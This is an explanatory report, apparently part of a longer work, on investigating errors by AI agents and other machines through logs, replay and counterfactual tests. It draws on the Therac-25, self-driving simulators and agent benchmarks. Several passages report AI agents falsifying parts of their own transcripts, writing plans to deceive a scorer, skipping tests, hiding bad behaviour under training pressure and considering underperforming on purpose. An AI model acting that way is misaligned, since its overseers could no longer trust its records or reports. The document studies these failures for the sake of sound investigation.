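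Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but they don't know whether it did, or whether the agents would otherwise have achieved their aim. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

More seriously, the agents themselves had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and easy to spot. They may have missed subtler ones, so the 7% is best read as a minimum.

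The choice of transcripts also affected the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196 from agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues say they substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit. If they had stopped after the first, their account would have been much less complete, even though the transcripts were genuine.

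### Events that never reach the log

An investigator can't recover an event that nothing recorded. In Tempe, the operator's phone was outside the cabin camera's view. Ezell and colleagues note that the log of an agent that uses a web browser may consist of screen snapshots, which don't show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. In the July incident, most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the system had reset the agent's workspace. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services that the copy of the message board did not cover.

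A developer may also delete a complete log before anyone needs it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to store nothing by default for some approved customers. If a business discovers in March that its agent made a wrong payment in January, the transcript may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage where errors are more likely or could do more harm, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

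The best way to deal with missing events is to compare the main record with a second one. The Tempe car's factory-fitted Volvo modules kept their own data on its motion, and the NTSB checked that these agreed with Uber's log. Similarly, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. They could therefore quantify what was missing, which the researchers who count road crashes could do only roughly.

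Neither comparison would reveal an event that both records missed. But once engineers discover that a log lacks something important, they can usually start recording it, an improvement nobody can make to a nurse's memory. Every later error of that kind will then leave a trace.

### What written reasoning is worth

Investigators can't assume that an agent's written reasoning records why it acted, because a model generates its reasoning in the same way as the rest of its text and may leave out the factor that determined the action. Suppose training has left a model with a habit of choosing the first item in any list. Its reasoning might list that item's merits without mentioning its position. Ezell and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) for evidence that written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produces a model's answer.

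Developers can make this worse by accident. Ezell and colleagues also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that strong penalties for writing about cheating can lead a model to hide its bad behaviour. Before such training, the model's written reasoning had been useful evidence. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote out its strategy for skipping the tests its code was supposed to pass.

Machines therefore have a similar problem to the one Mullainathan complains of in people, who construct their explanations after the fact. A model's written reasoning has one advantage over a person's later account, because the model produces it before acting and can't adjust it to fit the result. It is also much stronger evidence of a bad plan than of a good one. If an agent writes that it will trick the scorer and then tries to do so, the reasoning and the recorded action support each other. If the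 reasoning looks innocent, the agent may still have acted for a reason it didn't write down.

The agents were unusually frank in the July transcripts and wrote at length about deceiving the scorer. They wanted to change the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues saw little interest among them in disguising their reasoning. This supports the investigators' account of the agents' motives, though it does not show that every agent was so open, because an agent that left its plans out of its reasoning would have been harder to find.

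Despite these faults, the written reasoning can contain information that no other record does. In one test that Kirgis and colleagues describe, OpenAI's model o3 considered doing badly on purpose before it gave an honest answer. The answer alone would not have revealed this. Written reasoning is best used as a source of hypotheses to check against what the agent did.

### Logs too long for people to read

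A log is useful only if someone examines it. Before the Tempe crash, Uber could have used its recordings to check whether operators were watching the road, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. AI agents make this problem much bigger because their logs can be so long. Dubois and colleagues ran 40 hacking challenges ten times each and allowed up to 2.5 million tokens, or word fragments, per attempt. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 120 hours to read one transcript of that length.

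A word search saves time but misses a lot. In that test the agents did worse than expected, and a few transcripts showed that some had refused to carry out steps they described as "too dangerous". Dubois and colleagues then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but by reading transcripts, the team found others that used none of these words, because different models refuse in different ways.

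Researchers therefore ask language models to read the logs, which invites the objection that one unreliable model is checking another. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a particular behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They also recommend that researchers define the behaviour precisely, then compare the model's labels with human ones on transcripts that weren't used to write the definition. For a rare and serious error, such as deleting a database, researchers can set the model to flag anything suspicious and have a person check every flagged case.

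This reply is convincing when people can define the error in advance and confirm each case quickly. The July incident met neither condition. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records, and it produced well over a thousand pages. They could check only part of its output, and they found errors they had missed for some time. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

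The investigators found the material confusing too. They at first thought "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but nobody could have read so much in six days. Their counts of messages and agents, which come largely from direct searches of the data, are therefore more reliable than their stories about individual agents, many of which they knew only from the model's summaries.

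## Can a machine error be made to happen again?

A log records one occurrence of an error. Investigators usually want to reproduce the error before they trust an explanation of it. In the 1980s, engineers failed to reproduce a fatal error in a machine much simpler than an AI agent.

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records.

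On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to treat a man's back. She typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, so she moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to accept the other entries and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that indicated an underdose. It often stopped for minor reasons, so she resumed the treatment, and it stopped again with the same message. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations estimated that the man had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the treatment.

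Two AECL engineers spent the next day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose anyone. AECL suggested an electrical problem, but an outside firm found none, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also received a fatal overdose.

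This time she remembered exactly what she had done. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until the message reappeared, and they found that the error depended on typing speed. She had entered so many prescriptions that she corrected them very quickly, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce the error at will. An AECL engineer rang the next day to say that he couldn't reproduce it. After Hager explained that the typing had to be fast, AECL got a similar malfunction on its own machine.

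The Therac-25's software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it checked for corrections only at the start of that period. If the operator switched from X-rays to electrons after that check, the new choice appeared on the screen and one part of the program moved the equipment into position for electrons, but another part kept the beam settings for X-rays, which need a beam current about 100 times as strong. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Leveson and Turner took this account from AECL's description of the code and said that the description left some questions open.

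When engineers cannot reproduce an error, they may record the wrong cause. After a Therac-25 overdosed a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL could not reproduce the fault and blamed a small switch that reported the position of the equipment. It modified the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably software. Another Therac-25, in Yakima, Washington, already had the modification when it injured a patient that December. The hospital's physicist later wrote that AECL's figure was one reason the staff had not suspected the machine.

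Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his older Therac-20 had the fault found in Tyler, since the two models shared some software. At first he couldn't reproduce it either. Then he noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and then behaved normally for months. The students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger experimented with their editing sequences and traced the blown fuses to the same bug. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off, so the error had been happening without hurting anyone for as long as the centre had owned the machine.

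### Exact replay and resampling

Hager could produce Malfunction 54 whenever he liked, but he could not repeat either accident exactly. When different clinics simulated the fault, the dose varied greatly because the software started the beam at a different pulse rate on each machine. Nobody knows precisely how much radiation each patient received.

Hager had therefore reproduced the error, which is all that resampling attempts, but not the event, which would take an exact replay. An exact replay needs five things to match the original run:

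- **Software and weights.** The investigator needs the same version of everything, including the code that connects a model to its tools, and often the same type of chip. This is impossible if the developer has retired the model and kept no copy.
- **Inputs.** These include the user's request, any standing instructions and every sensor reading or tool result.
- **Random numbers.** A program computes its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed produces the same sequence, as long as the program draws the numbers in the same order.
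- **Timing.** AECL's engineer lacked this in April 1986. An exact replay of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have to reproduce the order in which hundreds of agents acted, and the transcripts did not give times for individual actions.
- **Outside state.** This covers whatever the system reads or changes beyond its own program, such as a database, a website or a clock.

Resampling lets the random numbers and timing vary, so it is much easier. It still needs the right model, inputs and outside state.

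### Why a language model can answer the same question differently

Developers can turn off the randomness in a language model's choice of words by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely next word. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer, but in practice the answer often changes, as Horace He explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

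The explanation begins with arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. He gives this example, in which 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that it has no digits left to record the difference, so subtracting the large number leaves zero. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. Changing the order usually makes a much smaller difference. He also had a computer add eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders. It produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

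A language model calculates a score for each possible next word, and each score depends on many sums. The chips that run the model divide this work among processors. Work by He shows that the varying answers do not come mainly from processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. When he ran one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

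The main cause is the number of other people using the server. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. A large batch provides enough work for each processor to handle a whole sum. With a small batch, some processors would sit idle, so the software may split a sum of 1,000 numbers into four pieces of 250, give each piece to a different processor and add the four results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the score. If two words have almost equal scores, the change can reverse their order, so the model chooses a different word and continues its answer from there.

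He tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model, by asking it 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 word fragments, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The server would produce the same answer again if it received exactly the same requests from everyone at the same moment. But a log of one customer's conversation doesn't contain the other customers' requests, so even a complete transcript may not be enough to reproduce the answer exactly.

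### The price of identical answers

The remedy is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. He rewrote the necessary kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. The new software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first version of the new software took 55 seconds, and a version with one improved component took 42, about 60% longer than the standard.

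Other engineers have since reduced this slowdown. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, described a repeatable mode built on He's work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the remaining slowdown at about 34%. According to *Vosti* (2026), SGLang, its rival vLLM and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have all added such modes to software that companies use to serve customers.

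Making answers repeatable can still slow a busy server substantially. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for a repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why engineers use repeatable modes mainly for debugging and verification. In *CoRun* (2026), matrix multiplication, the most common operation in a language model, slowed by a factor of up to 36.

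*LLM-42* and *CoRun* propose more efficient methods. *LLM-42* lets the server write its answer quickly, then checks it in a fixed order and rewrites any part that does not match. *CoRun* keeps the fast kernels and fills empty places so that every batch has the same shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch's shape, which wastes computing power when few requests are running.

Developers can replay an error exactly only if repeatable mode was on when it happened, so they have to accept the overhead on every request they might later want to examine. Suppose a customer gets a wrong answer from an ordinary server, and the developer later reruns the question in repeatable mode. The developer will get the same answer every time, but it may not be the one the customer saw. In He's experiment, the repeatable software always gave the same answer, but a customer on the ordinary server could have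 received any of 80.

### A fault that changed when engineers looked for it

Even a company with full control of its servers can struggle to reproduce a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. The hardest to diagnose was in the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's AI chips.

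To save time, the Claude models used an approximate method to find the most likely next words. A bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely word occasionally went missing and wrote a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the bug in the approximate method.

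The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. As in Hager's investigation, the engineers had to discover a condition that nobody had thought of as an input.

The engineers eventually reduced the problem to a short piece of code that failed on the Google chips and gave correct results on an ordinary processor. This was much better evidence than a collection of bad answers, because other people, including the Google engineers who had developed the method, could run the code. But the engineers never reproduced the bug on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models they thought it might have affected. They sensibly withdrew the suspect code from that model anyway, but an error catalogue could list Sonnet 4 only as a possible case.

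Anthropic gives two other reasons for the slow diagnosis. Its standard tests did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had occurred, so they sometimes lacked the inputs needed for a replay.

### Hidden state in an agent's world

Investigators can avoid the model's variability by repeating the actions recorded in an agent's transcript, without running the model again, and checking whether the result is the same. Liu and Lu (2026) tried this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, using AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps in which agents perform tasks by writing code. They selected all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs by an agent based on GPT-4o.

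For each failure, Liu and Lu started a fresh copy of AppWorld and ran the agent's recorded code unchanged. The first method used the declared settings, including the seed, and the second also reset the random number generator before every step. They tried each method twice per case and counted a replay as successful only if both attempts matched the archive. The table gives the number of successes out of 71.

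| What had to match | Declared settings | Random numbers reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Test verdict only | 70 | 70 |

By the strictest standard, the declared settings reproduced only 59% of the failures, and resetting the random numbers reproduced another 26 failures. With the declared settings, most of those 26 had differed from the originals in a trivial way. When an agent logs in to one of the simulated apps, the app issues a login credential with a random expiry time, and 25 replays printed a different time from the original. Liu and Lu let these replays run to the end, and 24 finished with the same database changes and verdict as the archive. The other exceeded its time limit under both methods, so its final state is unknown.

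When Liu and Lu ignored the printed text, the two methods differed in only four cases. In those four, the replays left different data in the simulated phone app, but the verdict was the same because AppWorld's tests check whether the agent did its task and don't cover every entry in the database.

An investigator who wants to know whether the agent's code led to the recorded failure can therefore be fairly satisfied with the replays. Someone who wants to continue from the end of a run, perhaps to try a correction, needs more. Liu and Lu demonstrated this using a run with 20 logins. Both methods reproduced its printed output, database changes and verdict. After each replay, Liu and Lu ran the same extra program, which logged out of the music app and tried to create a playlist with a credential from an earlier login.

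The app created the playlist after the replay with the declared settings but refused after the other replay. Resetting the random numbers before each step had made the app issue the same credential 20 times, so logging out also cancelled the earlier login. AppWorld kept its list of cancelled credentials outside the database that Liu and Lu had compared, so anyone who compared only the records would have judged the two replays equally good. The list is an example of hidden state, which is information that affects what a system does next but does not appear in the record.

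The study is small, covering one old version of AppWorld and one model. The login case shows that hidden state can matter, but not how often it does. Liu and Lu found no discrepancies in 12 cases from a different benchmark. They reran fixed code, which cannot react to what it reads. A live agent might have acted differently after reading a different expiry time, so some of the 24 harmless mismatches might not have been harmless with the model running.

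### Driving simulators that disagree with themselves

Engineers have a similar problem with simulated cars. Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nobody has changed anything. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) looked for flaky tests in two widely used simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They generated random driving scenes and ran each one several times from the same starting point.

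In one scene, the car avoided a cyclist in one run and hit him in another. In a different scene, the car drove normally in one run, but in another it left the road, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building. Across five combinations of simulator and driving software, the proportion of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others ranged from 1% to 74%, depending partly on which safety rule the test checked.

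The range is so wide that no single rate describes driving simulators. Tests that only checked whether the car kept to its lane were the most consistent. CARLA was more consistent than BeamNG, and driving software with separate modules for each job was more consistent than a single neural network that controlled the whole car. Other estimates also vary. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports flakiness in 1% to 5% of its tests, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of CARLA scenarios were potentially flaky because of bugs in the simulator and the way it draws images.

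*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists the likely sources of variation between runs of a simulated robot: the physics calculations, the rounding of numbers, the order in which the computer handles events, the response time of the robot's neural network, and delays in messages between its parts. Small differences like these can accumulate in a closed-loop replay. If a simulated car brakes a few hundredths of a second later, it is in a slightly different place when the next camera image arrives, so its software has a different image to interpret.

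Open-loop replay avoids much of this because the recorded images stay the same. Around 2018, an executive of the self-driving start-up Drive.ai told The Robot Report that his company needed to replay its cars' logs "in a synchronized fashion, and in a deterministic way". He was describing his own company's tools and gave no figures.

Researchers have often discarded flaky tests. This gives cleaner results, but it may remove the cases that an error catalogue needs most, such as a car that only just avoids a cyclist. Amini and colleagues detected many more failures by running each test several times and keeping the worst result. The increase ranged from 12 to 888 failures. The simulator, not the driving software, probably caused some of these extra failures, as it may have caused the crash into the building. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes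 running each test in two simulators and prioritizing the failures on which they agree. This helps to filter out failures caused by one simulator's faults, although both simulators could be unrealistic in the same way.

### Counting errors when exact replay fails

If a cyclist scene ends in a crash on some runs and not on others, the useful entry for a catalogue is how often the car crashes. Resampling can supply that figure. Suppose an error has probability *p* each time an investigator reruns a case. The chance that it stays away on one rerun is 1 − *p*. If the reruns are independent of one another, the chance that it stays away on all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

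1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For an error with a probability of 3%, the chance that it never appears in 100 reruns is 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%. The investigator therefore has about a 95% chance of seeing it. Rarer errors need many more attempts:

| Probability of the error on each rerun | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
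| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The same formula shows how much an investigator can conclude from reruns that produce no errors. After 299 such reruns, an error rate of 1% is unlikely, because the error would probably have appeared by then, but a rate of 0.1% is still quite possible. In He's experiment, "New York City" appeared in eight of 1,000 answers. Someone who asked only 100 times would have had roughly a 45% chance of never seeing it.

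Estimating how often an error occurs takes more reruns than seeing it once. If it appears three times in 100 attempts, the true rate could reasonably lie between about 0.6% and 8.5%. Even this rough estimate is far more than researchers can usually learn about human errors. The Halden study had fourteen crews, and an error with a 3% probability would have only about a 35% chance of appearing at least once in a group that size.

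The calculation depends on the reruns being independent and on the error having the same probability each time, and neither condition is certain. Another of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Once the system had sent a request to the wrong server, it was likely to send the follow-up requests there too. An engineer whose requests went to the right server could have repeated a customer's question hundreds of times without seeing the fault, while the customer kept seeing it. For such a fault, reruns spread across different servers and times of day are much more informative than the same number made in one session.

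Repeating a test doesn't help if the investigator leaves out the condition that causes the error. AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day, but with slow typing they may have had no chance of producing a Malfunction 54, however many times they tried. Hager reproduced the error because the operator could tell him what she had done.

For AI agents, the main obstacle is often the time and effort needed to restore the situation. Rerunning a task from the beginning can take hours, and the agent may never reach the point where it went wrong. Investigators can save time by restarting it just before the error, but then they need a copy of its surroundings at that moment, including any hidden state of the kind that Liu and Lu found. They can copy a simulated world or a company's test database. If the agent was negotiating by email with a real customer, they can restore the messages, but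 they can't return the customer to an earlier state.

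## Can a replay show what caused an error?

An investigator who can reproduce an error still has to find out what caused it. To check the explanation of the Tempe crash, engineers could rerun the recorded drive with software that keeps the woman's past positions when her label changes, and see whether the car brakes in time. If that is the only change and the outcome differs, this counterfactual replay is good evidence about the cause. Keeping everything else the same is hard, though, because other people and machines react to what a car or an agent does.

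### What a recorded drive can test

In a hypothetical near-collision, a self-driving test car is travelling at 30 mph on a city street, with another car 50 feet behind it, when a pedestrian steps out between two parked vans. The software is slow to respond, so the human operator takes over and steers around the pedestrian at almost full speed. Nobody is hurt. Engineers then write a new version of the software and want to know whether it would detect the pedestrian sooner and respond safely.

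The engineers can answer the first question with open-loop replay. They feed the recorded camera and lidar data to the new version and note when it labels the pedestrian. The new software's output doesn't affect how she appears in the first images, so the engineers can compare the two versions fairly.

A replay can't show what would have happened if the new version had been driving. Suppose the new version commands hard braking. The recording still contains images from a car that swerved and kept its speed. After one second of hard braking, the real car would have been some ten feet further back, and its cameras would have recorded different images. The engineers can therefore judge only whether the first command was sensible.

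In closed-loop replay, the simulated test car brakes. The driver behind it kept going in the recording because the test car did. If the simulator repeats her recorded path, her car passes straight through the braking test car. A real driver would have braked too, but the engineers have to assume how quickly. At 30 mph she covers 44 feet per second. If both cars brake equally hard, she stops with six feet to spare if she reacts in one second, but hits the test car if she takes one and a half. The engineers could therefore record a crash or a safe stop for the same software, depending on the reaction time they assume.

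*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, dealt with this. When an operator took over from the software, engineers simulated what the car would otherwise have done, starting from its position and speed just before the takeover. They checked whether the simulated path overlapped with the recorded position of another road user, such as a vehicle behind. If necessary, they simulated the other road users' behaviour as well.

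They used a model of normal human behaviour for that, which Waymo had based on published research and its own. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company called this an active area of research and said that neither simulation nor real driving alone could give enough information to decide whether its cars were ready.

### Fatal crashes with a different driver

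Waymo used closed-loop replay to estimate how its software would have behaved in fatal crashes (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, 2021). The team started with every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then excluded those in situations that Waymo's cars would not face, such as crashes outside their operating area (Waymo, *Replaying real life*, 2021). That left 72 crashes, 20 of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The team reconstructed each crash and put a simulated Waymo car in the place of one of the people involved.

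In 52 simulations, the Waymo car replaced the driver who had started the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes. In the others, it replaced the driver responding to another person's mistake. According to 9to5Google, it avoided 82% of those crashes without hard braking or an urgent swerve. Claims Journal (2021) reported that the car failed to avoid a crash or reduce its severity only when another vehicle hit the car from behind.

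The perfect score in those 52 simulations is good evidence that the original driver's behaviour mattered, but weak evidence about how the software handles an emergency. Software that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights may never enter the situation that led to the crash. The second group is a harder test, although it depends more on the simulated behaviour of other people. The team also had to work from reconstructions, without the kind of sensor log that Uber had from Tempe.

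The 82% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the same crashes an attentive person would have avoided. Waymo later ran a model of an attentive driver through the reconstructed crashes in which its car had to respond to somebody else, except those in which it was hit from behind. The driving before each emergency was the same for the model as for Waymo's software, so the test compared only their last-moment responses.

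Waymo had a stake in the result. Its director of safety research said the study helped validate the company's belief that replacing human drivers with its software could improve road safety. Claims Journal pointed out that the study was not an independent assessment. Outsiders could not have repeated the simulations without Waymo's software.

For an error catalogue, the choice of crashes is a more serious limitation. They all involved human drivers, so the simulations can show whether software repeats human errors, but they are unlikely to reveal errors that only software makes. For example, human crashes would probably not include one caused by losing track of a pedestrian's direction each time she was reclassified as a different kind of object.

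Simulated drivers can also behave unlike real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares crashes from three simulation programs with real crashes. Real drivers brake harder as the collision approaches. In two of the programs, LD-scene and Strive, the simulated drivers mostly kept accelerating towards the self-driving car. The third, CrashSim, reproduced the braking, though CrashSim's developers made the comparison themselves.

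A car that can't avoid a simulated driver who accelerates into it might cope well with one who brakes. Conversely, a simulated driver who brakes too readily will prevent crashes, and the software will wrongly get the credit. To attribute a simulated crash to the driving software, engineers therefore have to show that the result holds across a range of plausible human reactions. They also have to repeat the simulation, because Amini and colleagues found that simulators often gave different results for the same test.

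### Changing one step of an agent's run

An agent that works in a simulated office is easier to replay than a car in traffic, because researchers can restore the entire simulation. Canale and Soulis (2026) used this in *ReplayRCA* to test whether language models can diagnose other models' failures. They simulated an online retailer's back office and gave agents tasks such as compensating a customer for late deliveries. To do this correctly, an agent had to find the current policy among outdated ones, notice a memo that changed some delivery dates and subtract refunds the customer had already received. A program then compared the final refunds, emails and stock changes with the correct ones.

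When an agent failed, they tested each diagnosis as follows:

1. A second model, the diagnoser, read the whole transcript. It knew that the agent had failed but not why. It chose one step and one action to replace the agent's own.
2. The program restarted the office and repeated the recorded actions up to that step, checking that every result matched the original exactly.
3. It carried out the replacement action and showed the agent the result. The agent then continued without help. The program did this five times, because the agent could make different choices each time.
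4. It went back to the same step, carried out the agent's original action and let the agent continue five more times.

The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

causal repair = (successes after the replacement ÷ 5) − (successes after the original action ÷ 5)

Suppose an agent pays a refund based on an outdated policy, and the diagnoser replaces the payment with a command to open the current policy. The agent then completes the task in four of five attempts, compared with one of five after its original action. The causal repair is the difference between these success rates, 80% minus 20%, or 60 percentage points. If the agent had also succeeded in four of five attempts after its original action, the causal repair would be zero, because the replacement would have made no difference.

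When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps with the original action, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the subtraction, a worthless diagnosis could appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

They also had to prevent the diagnoser from telling the agent what to do. An email containing the full solution would count as a single action, but the test would then measure the diagnoser's ability to do the task. The program deleted or shortened any free text in the replacement action, so the diagnoser could influence the agent only by changing something in the office or making the agent look at something.

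Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points and an uncertainty range of 40 to 63, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with 32.3. Thirteen models make 78 pairs to compare, so some differences would look significant by chance. None remained significant after a correction for this, so the ranking is weak evidence of which models are better. Letting Haiku reason for longer raised its score by 15.2 points, most of the 19-point gap between first and last place.

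There were five failures that none of the models repaired. Canale and Soulis think some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action can't undo.

The scores for individual failures are less reliable than the averages, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to explain a particular incident. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice, with similar average scores of 37.1 and 33.5 points. But it chose the same step both times in only 74% of cases, and its score on a given failure changed by 21 points on average.

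The method also needs failures that recur. Canale and Soulis began with 124 failed runs, excluding any that ended because of a technical fault or a step limit. They kept the 62 failures that the agents reliably repeated and dropped the other half because the agents succeeded too often when they tried again.

A stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced only three recurring failures in 210 attempts at the late-delivery tasks. When Canale and Soulis replayed those failures with the original actions, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, so they could not use any of the three. This was one small trial, but it suggests that as agents improve, they may make fewer errors, with a larger share of them too erratic to explain by replay.

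### Why agreement with a label is weak evidence

Researchers can judge a model's diagnoses more easily without replay. They can ask people to read failed runs and mark the step where each one went wrong, then count how often the model picks the same step.

People agree fairly well on which step caused a failure. In *Repair or Resample* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people with software backgrounds independently examined 536 failures by teams of AI agents. All three chose exactly the same step in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did in 95.90%. But the same transcript can mislead several people, and a label counts only one step as correct, even when correcting a different step would also have worked.

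A high rate of agreement can also come from a pattern in the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always picks the last step, regardless of what happened in the run. On their test sets, the rule matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time. In most of the failed runs, the agent gave up while it could still have reached the goal, so no single step had made failure unavoidable. By convention, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end.

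Canale and Soulis cite the 67% to 96% as a finding about existing benchmarks, but it applies to test sets that Naagarajan and Streif built, with labels that people did not write. On other benchmarks the labelled step tends to come earlier. The finding still shows that a diagnoser can score well without understanding anything, so researchers need to check how a simple rule performs before they trust a score based on labels.

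Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for a decisive step, meaning the first action after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On those failures, always naming the last step did little better than chance. In Canale and Soulis's test, GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse when it had to change the last step, scoring 28.1 points compared with 45.2 when it could choose any step.

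Using labels would also have changed how the models ranked. When Canale and Soulis ranked their 13 models by how often each agreed with the step that the other models chose most often, GPT-6 Astra came first instead of eighth. The differences in repair scores are small, so the exact ranks are unreliable, but agreeing with a consensus and repairing a failure are evidently different skills.

Researchers can avoid the problem by creating the error themselves. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) took successful runs by a coding agent and inserted one fault into each, such as a wrong argument in a tool call. They then gave a language model 1,354 runs that had failed as a result. The model included the right type of fault among its suggestions in 98.7% of cases and listed it first in 62.0%, but it identified the exact step where the fault occurred in only 36.9%.

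That last figure partly reflects how answers were scored. When Wang and colleagues made an agent stop too early, the model always named the message immediately after the fault, which counted as a miss. It named the exact step or one next to it in 57.3% of all the runs. Even so, reading the transcript identified the kind of error much more reliably than its location. Transcripts are therefore more reliable for a catalogue that only sorts errors by kind than for one that also lists their causes.

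### Repair and luck

Agents vary so much from run to run that a second attempt may succeed even if the correction had no effect. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers often can't tell whether a failure comes from a real defect or from chance, and that current testing tools give them little help with replay.

Luan and colleagues measured how often failed tasks succeed by chance when they are run again. They had three systems, each a team of agents, attempt 200 tasks that involved using websites. Restarting the failed tasks from the beginning up to three times, without advice, repaired 6.90% of them. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer repaired 4.29%, and using a separate critic repaired 3.73%, so the advice did no better than trying again.

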